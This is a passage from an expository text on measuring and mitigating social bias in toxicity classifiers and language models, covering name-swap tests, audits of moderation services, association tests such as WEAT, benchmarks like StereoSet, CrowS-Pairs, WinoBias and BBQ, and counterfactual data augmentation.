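Both versions showed more bias on the real comments than on the templates. Harmless comments mentioning Black, gay or Jewish people tended to score too high, while those mentioning men, Christians or Asian people were the least affected. On comments of under 100 characters, version 6 did better than version 1 for most groups. The exceptions included Black and Asian people, for whom Jigsaw had added no harmless text. The two versions differed much less on comments of all lengths. Jigsaw had added most of the new text at short lengths,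 where the training data were most skewed, so the uneven improvement is what one would expect if the added text caused it. Someone who looked only at the templates would therefore have been too optimistic about longer comments.

### Changing the name in a real comment

Template sentences are short and blunt, and they cover only the terms someone thought to list. They are good at revealing a large error tied to a particular word, but a good result on them is weaker evidence that a classifier treats groups equally in ordinary writing. Real comments better reflect ordinary writing, but labelling them for identity is expensive. They also don't allow a controlled comparison between groups, because people write different things about different groups.

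In *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases*, Prabhakaran, Hutchinson and Mitchell (2019) took 1,000 real comments from each of four online sources, all containing a pronoun such as "he" or "she". They replaced the pronoun with the names of controversial public figures, one after another, and recorded how a toxicity model's scores changed. On average, the highest and lowest scores for the same comment differed by 0.10 to 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1. Some differences were larger; for example, "I hate Justin Timberlake" scored 0.90 and "I hate Rihanna" scored 0.69. Changing the name tended to affect the score more in comments that had low toxicity scores to begin with.

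To see how often this would change a decision, they compared the set A of comments flagged in their original form with the set B flagged after inserting a name:

label distance = 1 − |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The distance averaged between 0.10 and 0.40, depending on the threshold. Prabhakaran and colleagues take this to mean that roughly 10% to 40% of toxic labels could flip. Those percentages are a little too high, given how the distance is calculated. If a model flags 100 comments before the change and 100 after it, with 80 in common, it has dropped 20% of its original flags, but the distance is 1 − 80/120, or 0.33.

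Like the swap test for identity terms, this one needs no toxicity labels, but it assumes that the name shouldn't affect the score, which is sometimes false. Prabhakaran and colleagues point out that "he is like Hitler" and "he is like Gandhi" should get very different sentiment scores. They chose people whose names were likely to have strong associations, so their results don't measure the effect of an ordinary name. To test for bias against a nationality, caste or religious group, they suggest using names that are common in that group.

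### Audits of moderation services and language models

Companies that sell moderation services rarely reveal how their models work, so outside researchers have to test the models by sending them texts and examining the outputs. For *Lost in Moderation* (2025), Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues sent about five million queries to services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Jigsaw between March and August 2024. The services may have changed since then.

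One of the test sets, ToxiGen, is a partly machine-written collection that includes hateful sentences without slurs. Google's service flagged 385 of ToxiGen's 400 sentences about Jewish people. Since 200 of the 400 were harmless, it must have wrongly flagged at least 185. Perspective would have ranked first of the five on false positives alone, since it wrongly flagged only 1.2% of ToxiGen's harmless sentences overall, but it missed 75.4% of the hateful ones.

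Hartmann and colleagues also used pinned AUC. They had balanced hateful and harmless texts within each group, so the main objection to the measure doesn't apply. Perspective's pinned AUC on Jigsaw's own forum comments ranged from 0.86 for LGBTQIA+ people to 0.98 for Latino people.

They then swapped terms for minorities with terms for the corresponding majority, both in Dixon and colleagues' templates and in real posts. "Gay" and similar terms raised scores by an average of 0.24, compared with 0.05 for the broader LGBTQ+ label. OpenAI's service seemed the least sensitive to the swaps. The error rates for Google's service had led the researchers to expect a large bias against Muslims, but the swaps did not show one. They suggest that the false positives may have come from related words like "Islam". A swap test changes only the words on its list, so it can miss bias attached to other words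 people use when writing about a group.

Many developers now use general-purpose language models as moderators. Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, compared seven systems on identical sentences about 125 groups and found that they often reached different decisions. According to the Annenberg School for Communication's summary of that work, *AI platforms are inconsistent detecting hate speech*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral's moderation service treated a slur as harmful even in a sentence praising the group, while other systems seemed to go by the overall sentiment. Flagging such a sentence is a false positive only if one considers the sentence harmless.

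Malik, Sharma and colleagues (2025) found in *Who Speaks Matters* that models sometimes reversed their decision about whether a text was hate speech when the text signalled a different linguistic identity for the speaker. The rate of reversals varied by ethnicity and was lower in larger models.

One of the most careful recent tests is by Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*. In September 2026 they tested four language models from Chinese companies on HateCheck, a collection of 3,728 short test cases. It contains 421 templates with versions for seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. For each group, they calculated the excess error within these templates:

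excess error = average over templates of (error for this group − mean error for the other six groups)

An error counts as 1 and a correct answer as 0. Unlike FPED, this measure shows which group is worse off, and adding groups doesn't automatically make it larger.

Across all of HateCheck's harmless cases, the model GLM-5.3-Flash wrongly flagged 10.4% of those about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. But 8 of its 13 false positives about Black people involved reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes for only some of the groups. On the 96 harmless templates that all seven groups share, the excess for Black people was 3.6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.2 to 7.8. Most of the raw gap therefore came from the choice of test cases, though the model would still flag harmless posts by people who use reclaimed slurs.

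Al Hasan and Biswas similarly warn that raw refusal rates for chat models can mislead, because some groups appear more often in the toxic part of a benchmark and others in the benign part.

The disparity in missed hate speech was more robust to Wang and Song's controls. The model Hy4 Preview missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same statements about other groups, and DeepSeek Flash missed them 4.4 points more often. Hy4's explanation described "I have so much disdain for these women" as personal dislike, but with "trans people" in place of "women", it labeled the sentence hate speech. When Wang and Song gave the models a definition of hate speech that explicitly included sex, the gap fell to 6.7 points for Hy4 and 2.6 for DeepSeek, but both changes could have been due to chance.

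All four models had a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on hateful and on harmless cases) above 95%, but this good overall result concealed a problem for one group, as it did with Dixon and colleagues' held-back comments.

It is too early to conclude that false positives from harmless mentions of a group have mostly disappeared, because Wang and Song tested only four models on short English sentences. Small models with public weights can still make this older kind of mistake. In Hu's test, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B both wrongly flagged a personal disclosure about coming out to one's parents.

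Audits as large as Hartmann and colleagues' are expensive, though better sampling can reduce the cost. *Audit Me If You Can* (2026) describes a method that uses the classifier's answers so far to choose which comments to send next. In a test on hate speech detection, one version reached an error of 0.02 in estimating the gap between groups about 41 times as fast as a method that sampled a fixed share of each group.

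The Perspective audits will soon be impossible to repeat. Jigsaw says in its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* that the service will run until December 31, 2026, and that Jigsaw will not directly help users move to another tool. Researchers have studied Perspective itself and used it to measure the toxicity of other models' output. Those who used it for measurement will need another classifier, and they will have to measure its errors for each group before they can interpret its scores.

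## Measuring stereotyped associations in language models

Researchers can measure a model's error rates only on a specific task. Because developers reuse one pretrained model for many tasks, researchers have also looked for ways to measure its stereotypes directly. Intrinsic bias refers to the associations with social groups that they find in a model's vectors or word probabilities, apart from any task. Extrinsic bias is a difference between groups in the model's output on a task, such as its error rates or answers.

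Intrinsic tests are easy to run because they need no labelled examples or further training. But anyone who uses them to judge a debiasing method assumes that a lower score correlates with fairer behaviour.

### Associations between sets of words

The best-known intrinsic test is modelled on the Implicit Association Test (IAT), a psychological experiment in which people sort words into categories as fast as they can. They are quicker when two categories seem to belong together, such as flowers and pleasant words. Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) replaced reaction times with cosine similarities between word embeddings in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, an early draft of the paper by Caliskan and colleagues on human-like associations.

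Their Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) uses two sets of target words, X and Y, such as male and female names, and two sets of attribute words, A and B, such as career and family words. Each target word w gets a score:

s(w) = average of cos(w, a) over A − average of cos(w, b) over B

The score is positive if the name is nearer to the career words than to the family words. The effect size compares the two sets of names:

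d = (average of s over X − average of s over Y) / standard deviation of s over all the names

Suppose "John" and "Paul" score 0.10 and 0.06, while "Amy" and "Joan" score −0.04 and −0.08. The averages are 0.08 and −0.06, and the standard deviation of the four scores is about 0.073, so the effect size d is 0.14/0.073, or about 1.9, close to its maximum of 2. If every score were a tenth as large, d would still be 1.9. A large effect size therefore means the two sets of names are clearly separated, even if the cosines differ very little.

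To check that the result isn't due to chance, the researchers split the names into other pairs of equally sized sets and count how often the difference is larger. The table shows some of their results for GloVe, an embedding trained on 840 billion words of web text.

| Association | Effect size in people (IAT) | Effect size in vectors (WEAT) |
|---|---|---|
| Flowers with pleasant words, insects with unpleasant ones | 1.35 | 1.50 |
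| European American names with pleasant words, African American names with unpleasant ones | 1.17 | 1.41 |
| Male names with career, female names with family | 0.72 | 1.81 |
| Male words with mathematics, female words with the arts | 0.82 | 1.06 |

The two columns are not directly comparable. An IAT measures variation between people, while WEAT measures variation between words, so 1.81 doesn't mean the embedding is more biased than the public.

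Caliskan-Islam and colleagues also used names from a hiring experiment in which applicants with European American names were 50% more likely to be offered an interview than applicants with identical résumés and African American names. The European American names were closer to pleasant words than the African American names were (d = 1.50). This result is suggestive, but the study did not test a system that makes hiring decisions.

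*A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) cites a 2019 proof by Ethayarajh and colleagues that WEAT systematically overestimates bias.

Contextual models such as BERT have no single vector for a word. In *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders*, May, Wang and colleagues (2019) therefore put each word into short sentences like "This is Katie" and applied the WEAT formula to the sentence vectors. They used "semantically bleached" templates, intended to add little meaning of their own. In this Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT), the effect size for the association between gender and career or family was 1.74 for averaged GloVe vectors but 0.08 for BERT.

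May and colleagues warn against concluding that BERT had almost no gender bias. They argue that SEAT can detect bias but can't establish its absence. Some of their results also made little sense. Two tests that contrast the arts with mathematics and with science should give similar results, since both reflect the same stereotype. For BERT the p-values were 0.00001 and 0.14, and for GPT 0.89 and 0.0001. Possible explanations are that the templates have more meaning than intended, or that the cosine is a poor measure of similarity in these models.

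### Pronouns and sentence pairs

Since language models predict words, researchers can skip the vectors and compare probabilities. Pronoun ranking, which Kurita and colleagues introduced in 2019, compares "she" and "he" in sentences like "___ is a nurse". Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, used this version:

pronoun ranking bias = log(p_she / π_she) − log(p_he / π_he)

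Here p is the probability with the occupation visible, and π is the probability with the occupation hidden. Dividing by π corrects for the model's general preference for one pronoun.

The correction can reverse the result. In an example from *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (Delobelle, Tokpo and colleagues, 2021), BERT gives "He" a probability of 0.615 in "___ is a doctor". Suppose it gives "She" 0.30, and that with the occupation hidden it gives "He" 0.60 and "She" 0.20. Without the correction, the log ratio is log(0.30/0.615), or −0.72, which leans male. The correction divides each probability by its value with the occupation hidden, so the result becomes log(0.30/0.20) − log(0.615/0.60), or +0.38. This leans female because "doctor" raises the probability of "She" more than "He".

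Researchers disagree about whether to make this correction. Delobelle and colleagues mention earlier work on a Dutch model that treated its general preference for male pronouns as evidence of bias. A model that preferred "he" by the same factor for every occupation would get a corrected score of zero, though its text would still mention few women.

StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs use whole sentences written by crowdworkers. *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon* (Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues, 2021) describes how both work. StereoSet keeps the group fixed and changes what the text attributes to it. After "He is Arab", for example, a test of this kind compares the probabilities of two sentences, one calling the man a terrorist and the other calling him a pacifist. Other StereoSet items change a word within a single sentence. The bias score is the percentage of items in which the model prefers the stereotype,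 and 50% is ideal. A third, unrelated option checks whether the model can recognise sensible text.

CrowS-Pairs keeps the attribute and changes the group, as in the invented pair "Women can't drive" and "Men can't drive". Some group words are more common than others, which would distort a direct comparison of the two sentences. The test therefore scores only the words they share, hiding each one in turn:

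sentence score = sum of log P(shared word | rest of the sentence)

The model counts as preferring the stereotype if it assigns a higher probability to "can't drive" after "Women". As in StereoSet, the final score is the percentage of pairs in which the model prefers the stereotype.

A percentage counts a tiny preference as much as a huge one. It also gives more weight to categories with more items. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) points out that a model can look fairer on StereoSet overall because it improved on the categories with many items, while its biases about gender or religion remain.

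### Matched pairs and aggregate occupation bias

Lu and colleagues proposed a more general measure that keeps the size of each difference. It uses matched pairs, which are texts that differ only in the group they mention. If s is a score that the model gives to a text, and D is a set of matched pairs (a, b), the bias is the expected difference between the scores:

B(D) = average over the pairs of [s(a) − s(b)]

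For language models, they used the log probability of an occupation after an opening such as "He is a" or "She is a". The pronoun is already part of the opening, so it doesn't matter that one pronoun is more common. Their example gives these scores:

| Next word | After "He is a" | After "She is a" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| doctor | −9.72 | −9.77 | +0.05 |
| nurse | −8.99 | −8.97 | −0.02 |

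Exponentiating the first difference gives e^0.05, or about 1.05, so under the model "doctor" is about 5% more likely after "He is a" than after "She is a", while "nurse" is about 2% less likely.

A summary over many occupations has to deal with the opposite signs. Lu and colleagues define aggregate occupation bias (AOB) as

AOB = average over occupations of |B(D_o)|

where D_o contains the matched pairs for occupation o. For these two occupations the AOB is (0.05 + 0.02)/2, or 0.035. Without the absolute values, the average would be 0.015, and if the difference for "nurse" had been −0.05, it would have been zero. A model could then associate men with medicine and women with nursing as strongly as it liked and still appear unbiased.

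This happened in their experiments with coreference systems, where s is the score for linking an occupation to a pronoun. After one correction, a system had a signed average of only 0.07 but an AOB of 0.93, because most of its remaining associations cancelled out in the signed average.

Lu and colleagues average over the templates for an occupation before taking the absolute value. Chance differences between "The doctor ran because he was late" and "The doctor ate because he was hungry" can therefore cancel, but differences between doctors and nurses can't. Any remaining noise tends to raise the AOB, since it gives even an unbiased occupation a score above zero. The AOB doesn't show which gender the model favours, so it helps to report the signed average too. For the same coreference system before correction, the AOB was 2.95 and the signed average was 2.74, so nearly all of the bias was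 towards male pronouns.

The same formula measures intrinsic bias when s is a word probability and extrinsic bias when s comes from a system doing a task such as coreference resolution.

### Measuring bias on a task

WinoBias is a widely used test of gender bias in coreference resolution. Each sentence contains two occupations and a pronoun, as in "The janitor reprimanded the accountant because he got less allowance". Employment statistics determine which occupations count as male or female. If "he" refers to the janitor, the sentence fits the stereotype, and replacing "he" with "she" makes it contradict the stereotype. A system passes if it is equally accurate on both versions.

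In half of the sentences, the grammar determines who the pronoun refers to. Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025), in *Bias after Prompting*, gave these sentences to several language models as multiple-choice questions without worked examples. Falcon 40B was right on 98.3% of the sentences that fit the stereotype and 87.3% of those that went against it. Llama 3 70B scored 99.0% and 97.0%.

In the other half, the pronoun could grammatically refer to either occupation. Sivakumar and colleagues measured how much more often a model chose each occupation when the pronoun was male than when it was female, and then averaged the absolute differences. For Llama 3 70B, the result was 17.1% on the ambiguous sentences and 2.7% on the clear ones, so the model relied on stereotypes much more when the grammar didn't settle the answer.

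Bias in Bios tests a task closer to recruitment. It contains over 400,000 online biographies of people in 28 occupations, and the model has to predict each person's occupation. In the version Steed and colleagues used, the pronouns are missing, so any difference between men and women must come from other clues. The usual measure is the gap in true positive rates, the share of people in an occupation whom the model classifies correctly:

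gap for surgeons = P(predicted surgeon | woman, surgeon) − P(predicted surgeon | man, surgeon)

The dataset has no self-reported gender, so "woman" and "man" here refer to people whose biographies originally used "she" and "he". Steed and colleagues found that their classifier, based on the BERT-type model RoBERTa, was 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon whose biography used "he" as one whose biography used "she". An employer who used such a classifier to search for surgeons would miss a larger share of the women than of the men.

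BBQ, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, tests models on questions both with and without enough information to answer them. In an example from *I CAN DEBIAS* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), Daniel and Susan both get difficult mathematics questions in a job interview, and the model has to say who is good at mathematics, choosing from Daniel, Susan or "Can't answer". The ambiguous version gives no further information, so the correct choice is "Can't answer". The unambiguous version adds that Daniel got every question wrong and Susan got the job, which makes Susan the correct answer.

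A model that relies on stereotypes when the text doesn't give the answer does badly on the ambiguous questions. The unambiguous questions test whether the model follows a stereotype even when the text contradicts it. They also identify a model that always chooses "Can't answer", which would get a perfect score if all the questions were ambiguous.

### Faulty items in the benchmarks

Many of the sentence pairs don't clearly test a stereotype. Blodgett and colleagues took their paper's title from one such item in StereoSet. It begins with a sentence about liking Norwegian salmon, with "Norwegian" misspelled, and compares two continuations about an exchange student, who stars either in art shows or on the football team. The dataset labels this as a stereotype about race, but it is hard to say which race it concerns or what a fair model should prefer.

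Four of the researchers listed such flaws. They then checked random samples of 100 items from the datasets and all 120 templates in Winogender, a test similar to WinoBias that has one gendered occupation per sentence.

| Test | Items with none of the flaws | Items with no flaws beyond basic ones such as typos |
|---|---|---|
| StereoSet, within a sentence | 6% | 10% |
| StereoSet, next sentence | 0% | 9% |
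| CrowS-Pairs | 3% | 7% |
| WinoBias, solvable by grammar | 38% | 48% |
| WinoBias, needs world knowledge | 22% | 28% |
| Winogender | 58% | 59% |

Most items in StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs have problems that correcting the spelling and grammar would not fix. One CrowS-Pairs item contrasts a Scottish horse with an American one, but Scottish horses are not an oppressed group. Another compares "Vince was poor so he had very little money" with a version in which he is rich. A model should prefer the first sentence because poor people have little money by definition, but the benchmark would presumably count this preference as a stereotype about poor people.

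The coreference tests were better, perhaps because researchers wrote the sentences themselves and could control what changed. Many items still had problems, such as a "correct" answer that was wrong or unclear.

These percentages don't show how far the flaws change a model's score. Some flawed items may still detect a stereotype. For instance, an item that names a person "Terrance" or "Jeff" instead of stating their race still tests for racial stereotypes, though indirectly. But if two models differ by a few percentage points on CrowS-Pairs, it would be unwise to conclude that one is fairer without looking at the items that caused the difference.

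### Changing the template or the word list

A well-written test can still give unstable results. Delobelle and colleagues checked whether SEAT's bleached templates are interchangeable. They drew 20 random sets of ten occupations from lists of female-dominated and male-dominated jobs, and calculated each set's bias score in several templates. If the templates carried no meaning, the sets should have ranked in roughly the same order in every template.

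Bias scores were often inconsistent across sentence templates, and the correlations between templates were sometimes weak and sometimes negative. For example, "There is the ___" and "The ___ is there" contain the same words, but their bias scores had a slightly negative correlation. The results were more stable when the scores used the vector of the occupation word rather than BERT's vector for the whole sentence.

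Delobelle and colleagues also compared the words a model would put in each blank, using relative entropy, which is zero when two sets of predictions are identical. Compared with "This is the ___", the bleached templates, which are meant to carry little meaning, scored between 0.56 and 2.57. Two sentences that deliberately carried meaning, one about an engineer and one about a nurse, scored 4.70 and 5.02. The researchers took this as some support for bleaching. But when they counted only gendered words, which matter most for a gender test, one bleached template scored 0.83, higher than the nurse sentence at 0.72.

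The words chosen to represent each concept, often called seed words, can also heavily influence the measured bias. Delobelle and colleagues didn't test this themselves, but they cite 2021 work by Antoniak and Mimno that shows it.

In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) examined an existing Spanish version of WEAT. Its nouns for both science and art were mostly grammatically feminine, like "ciencia" and "novela". Spanish words of the same grammatical gender tend to have similar vectors, so the test was partly measuring grammar. The list also kept English names such as "Amy", which is uncommon in Spanish-speaking countries and sounds upper-class there. The researchers had to rebuild the lists before they could use the test.

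### Whether intrinsic scores predict behaviour

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues tested whether WEAT scores are related to bias on a task. They used embeddings from word2vec and from fastText, which builds a word's vector partly from the sequences of letters it contains. For each, they produced many versions with more or less bias, either by removing up to 5% of the training text or by moving the vectors of stereotyped word pairs closer together or further apart.

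They then put each version into a coreference system or a hate speech detector. In the English tests, the extrinsic measures were the gaps between men and women in precision (the share of a system's positive decisions that are correct) and recall (the share of true cases it finds). If WEAT were a good predictor, these gaps should have grown and shrunk with the WEAT score.

Across hundreds of trained models, no relationship held in all conditions:

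- In English coreference, WEAT had a moderate positive correlation with both gaps for word2vec, but no significant correlation for fastText.
- In English hate speech detection, it had no overall correlation with either gap. For recall, this was because two trends cancelled out. The correlation was moderately positive when the researchers altered the vectors and moderately negative when they altered the training text.
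- In Spanish hate speech detection, none of the conditions showed a positive correlation for gender.

Even the direction of the bias could depend on the embedding. With unaltered fastText vectors, the English detector's precision was 10 percentage points higher for hate speech aimed at men than for hate speech aimed at women. With word2vec vectors trained on the same kind of tweets, precision was 4 points lower for hate speech aimed at men than for hate speech aimed at women. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues concluded that researchers should not use WEAT to measure progress in debiasing.

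A weak correlation could mean that the tests measure different things, in which case associations might still affect behaviour. WEAT's word lists concern careers, science, art and family, and there is no obvious reason why an association between women and family should make a detector miss abuse of women.

*Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) tested this reply by repeating the analysis with word lists taken from the task datasets. WEAT then correlated moderately to highly with bias on WinoBias, but still little or not at all with bias in hate speech detection, so mismatched words explain part of the original result. Even with matched words, WEAT was a poor substitute for measuring bias on the task itself. An embedding with a WEAT score of 0 still had an F1 gap of about 0.1 on WinoBias, where F1 combines precision and recall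 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Evidence from contextual models is similarly mixed. *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations* (2022) compared 19 models and found that intrinsic and extrinsic measures did not necessarily correlate, even after correcting for mismatched metrics and noisy test data. Delobelle and colleagues found that bias on Bias in Bios correlated strongly with one variant of WEAT but less strongly with CrowS-Pairs. But they had only five models, and with five data points a correlation must be about 0.88 or higher to be statistically significant at the 5% level.

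The strongest support for the reply comes from Sivakumar and colleagues, who measured both intrinsic and extrinsic bias by how much a model's choice of occupation depended on the pronoun in a WinoBias question. The intrinsic test compared the probabilities the model assigned to the occupations as continuations of the question, and the extrinsic test prompted the same model to answer it. Across 40 occupations, the results of the two tests had a correlation of at least 0.94 in every model.

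A high correlation between two bias tests is less surprising when both use the same sentences. Earlier researchers had found a strong correlation between an intrinsic measure and several extrinsic ones, using the same dataset for both. When *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) took the intrinsic measure from WinoBias instead, the correlation disappeared (r² = 0.025, meaning one measure explained only 2.5% of the variation in the other).

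The reply is therefore right that mismatched measures can hide a link, but intrinsic tests still lack their main advantage. They seem to predict behaviour best when their words and sentences come from the task, and a researcher who has that material already has most of what is needed to test behaviour on the task directly. These studies also measure only correlation, so they don't show whether reducing an association causes fairer behaviour after further training, a claim known as the bias transfer hypothesis.

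*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) notes that researchers increasingly treat bias as a set of measurements that depend on context. On that view, a claim that a remedy "reduces bias" is incomplete unless it names the test used.

### What a BBQ score leaves out

BBQ suits chat models because it consists of ordinary questions, but its average scores can hide large differences between categories. Zhang and colleagues tested three small models with public weights on ambiguous questions in six categories, where the correct answer is "Can't answer". On average, Mistral-7B chose it 70.9% of the time, Llama-3-8B 66.6% and Llama-3.1-8B 76.4%. However, Llama-3.1-8B was correct on 92.4% of the questions about gender and only 58.4% of those about age.

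Accuracy doesn't show whether the wrong answers follow a stereotype. A model that guessed "Daniel" and "Susan" equally often would score zero on the question about mathematics without favouring either. To identify a stereotype, one has to count how many of the wrong answers name each person.

A correct answer doesn't prove that the underlying association is gone. Zhang and colleagues looked for "neurons" (here, single columns in the model's weight matrices) whose activity differed between biased and unbiased answers. When they switched off a selection of these, making up less than 2% of the model's parameters, Llama-3-8B's accuracy on the ambiguous questions fell from 66.6% to 2.3%, far below the 33% expected from random guessing. The model still gave valid answers, but it almost always named a person.

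Zhang and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the neurons help models avoid biased answers. If so, a model can score well on BBQ by suppressing a stereotype that it would otherwise use. The accuracy figures alone support only the narrower conclusion that the neurons were necessary for saying that the answer was unknown, because giving either name counts as an error.

Fairness on multiple-choice questions may also fail to carry over to other kinds of text. Zhang and colleagues compared several ways of making models fairer, using open-ended questions, tests of implicit bias, and jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered all three models' open-ended fairness scores by 1.4% to 4.5%. A method that relied on prompt instructions reduced Mistral's performance under jailbreak attacks by 15.9%. Their own method, which trained only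 the selected neurons on BBQ questions, improved results on these tests too. Gains on BBQ can therefore generalise, but confirming that they have requires separate tests.

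## Balancing and swapping the training text

If a classifier treats the word "gay" as a sign of toxicity, a developer can correct this by adding harmless text that contains the word to the training data. A developer can also swap words that refer to social groups in the existing text, such as "he" and "she", so that "doctor" appears equally often with each. Swapping also works for language models, which learn from text without toxicity labels.

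### Adding harmless examples

Suppose 60 of the 100 training comments containing a term are toxic, compared with 10% of all comments. For those 60 to make up only 10% of the comments with the term, there have to be 600 such comments, so the developer needs to add 500 harmless ones. In general, if T of the N comments with a term are toxic and the overall toxic share is p,

number to add = T/p − N

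Dixon and colleagues did this for the terms most overrepresented in toxic comments. They balanced each range of comment lengths separately, because toxic comments tend to be short and their classifier was sensitive to length. In the example, suppose 45 of the 50 short comments with the term are toxic, as are 15 of the 50 long ones, while 15% of all short comments and 5% of all long ones are toxic. To match those overall rates, the developer needs to add 45/0.15 − 50 = 250 short non-toxic texts and 15/0.05 − 50 = 250 long ones. If all 500 were long, 90% of the short comments with the term would still be toxic, and the classifier could keep flagging short comments that contain it.

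The problem had arisen because harmless comments with these terms were rare, so Dixon and colleagues instead took 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles and assumed they were harmless. They checked 1,000 of them and found that 99.5% were. The passages added only 3.6% to the original 127,820 comments.

Any extra text might have helped, so the researchers also trained a control classifier with 4,620 randomly chosen passages. They trained each version ten times.

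| Measure | Original data | Random additions | Balanced data |
|---|---|---|---|
| FPED | 74.13 | 77.72 | 52.94 |
| FNED | 36.73 | 36.91 | 30.73 |
| AUC on the template sentences | 0.952 | 0.946 | 0.960 |
| AUC on ordinary comments | 0.960 | 0.957 | 0.959 |

Balancing reduced FPED by 29% with almost no effect on ordinary comments. If the figures are sums over the ten runs, as seems likely, the average gap per term fell from about 15 percentage points to 11. Adding random passages didn't reduce FPED at all, so the improvement came from the choice of passages, not from having more text. FNED also fell, by 16%, although the researchers had added only harmless text and mainly hoped not to worsen the problem of missed toxic comments.

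The classifier's errors also became more even on sentences like "I am a ___ person, ask me anything", which don't resemble an encyclopedia. This suggests that it hadn't only learned that encyclopedia prose is harmless. A more serious limitation is that most of the measured bias remained. The method also requires someone to identify the affected terms in advance.

### Adding a swapped copy of each text

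Counterfactual data augmentation (CDA) changes the words that appear together instead of the share of toxic texts. Lu and colleagues define it using an intervention c, a rule that changes the group words in a text x. If D is a set of texts with correct answers y, the augmented set is

D ∪ {(c(x), y) : (x, y) ∈ D}

The developer keeps every original text and adds a copy that swaps the gendered words but keeps the same answer. In coreference resolution, for example, the answer records which words refer to the same person. If "he" refers to the doctor in the original, "she" refers to the doctor in the copy. Gender then becomes less useful for predicting the answer. Training text for a language model has no separate answers, so the developer adds only the swapped text.

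Lu and colleagues' naive intervention uses a list of word pairs, such as he/she, actor/actress and king/queen, and replaces every listed word with its partner. Their grammatical version adds two rules:

- "Her" becomes "him" when it is an object and "his" when it is possessive. The program uses part-of-speech tags to tell them apart. Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues (2019), in *It's All in the Name*, give the example "her teacher was proud of her", which becomes "his teacher was proud of him".
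- Gendered words stay the same if they refer to someone with a proper name. Otherwise "Queen Elizabeth" would become "King Elizabeth". Coreference labels show which words refer to a named person.

Both versions reduced gender bias in Lu and colleagues' experiments. But swapping only changes words on the list, and it can produce implausible sentences or make a sentence's original label incorrect.

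If a text has ten sentences about doctors, eight with "he" and two with "she", the swapped copies have two with "he" and eight with "she". The combined text has ten of each, so it no longer associates doctors with "he" more than with "she".

| Training text | Sentences with "he" | Sentences with "she" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Original plus swapped copies | 10 | 10 | 20 |
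| Each sentence swapped with probability 0.5 | 5 on average | 5 on average | 10 |
| Swapped copies only | 2 | 8 | 10 |

Augmentation balances the genders exactly in every context. If "surgeon" appears with "he" 95 times and "she" 5 times, each pair occurs 100 times afterwards. The developer needs to know only which words carry gender, not which occupations are stereotyped.

### Substitution and first names

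Hall Maudslay and colleagues were concerned that duplication makes text statistically unnatural. If every sentence has a copy, a word that isn't on the swap list always occurs an even number of times, never just once. The text also has fewer distinct words than natural text of the same length. They found it hard to predict how this would affect word embeddings, so they proposed counterfactual data substitution, which swaps the gendered words in a randomly chosen half of the text without adding copies.

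In the ten-sentence example, each sentence ends up with "he" with probability 0.5, whichever pronoun it started with. The expected count is five, but a seven-to-three split would not be unusual. This variation matters less in a large corpus. Hall Maudslay and colleagues make the random choice once per document, so that a person doesn't change gender from one sentence to the next. If all ten sentences came from one document, the split would be either eight to two or two to eight, so the method relies on a word appearing in many documents.

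Substitution also makes training faster than adding swapped copies does, since word2vec's training time is proportional to the amount of text. The difference is larger when a developer swaps several attributes. Making copies for every combination of two binary attributes would quadruple the text, while substitution leaves its length unchanged.

They also objected to Lu and colleagues' rule for proper names. In text like "Tom ... He is a successful and powerful executive", the rule leaves "he" unchanged, so the copy repeats the association between "he" and "executive". Suppose the eight "he" sentences about doctors all concern people with names and the two "she" sentences don't. The copies of the eight still contain "he", and the copies of the other two now do as well. The augmented text then has 18 sentences with "he" and 2 with "she", which is more skewed than the original.

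Hall Maudslay and colleagues also swapped first names. Each name needed a partner that was about as common and as strongly associated with one gender. If "John" became "Taylor", a name that both men and women use, the swap would hardly change the gender. If "James" became "Sybil", a rare name would appear in all the contexts of a common one and would become a sign of male contexts. They used United States birth records to plot each name by how many people of its main gender and of the other gender had it. An algorithm then paired the 2,500 most frequent male names with the 2,500 most frequent female ones, minimising the total distance between partners. To avoid swapping the ordinary words "rose" and "mark", they used software that recognises names in context.

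They tested these methods on word2vec embeddings of news text and Wikipedia. On a WEAT test of the association between gender and art or mathematics, the effect sizes were:

| Treatment | News text | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.32 | 1.64 |
| Naive augmentation | 0.67 | 1.58 |
| Substitution with name swapping | −0.19 | 1.05 |

The methods were much less effective on Wikipedia, where naive augmentation had almost no effect on this test. WEAT also captures only part of the bias, because words like "football" and "business" can stay close together after having both appeared with male words, even when neither is close to "he" anymore.

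To measure this indirect bias, the researchers took the 1,000 most gendered words in the untreated embedding and checked whether they still formed a male and a female cluster after treatment. Substitution with name swapping reduced the purity of the clusters by 58% for news text and 39% for Wikipedia. However, the vectors still contained plenty of information about gender. A classifier trained on some of the formerly gendered words predicted which gender others had leaned towards with 88.9% accuracy on Wikipedia.

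The vectors lost little quality. The correlation between their similarities and human judgements of word similarity fell from 0.385 to 0.380 for news text and from 0.368 to 0.362 for Wikipedia.

### Languages with grammatical gender

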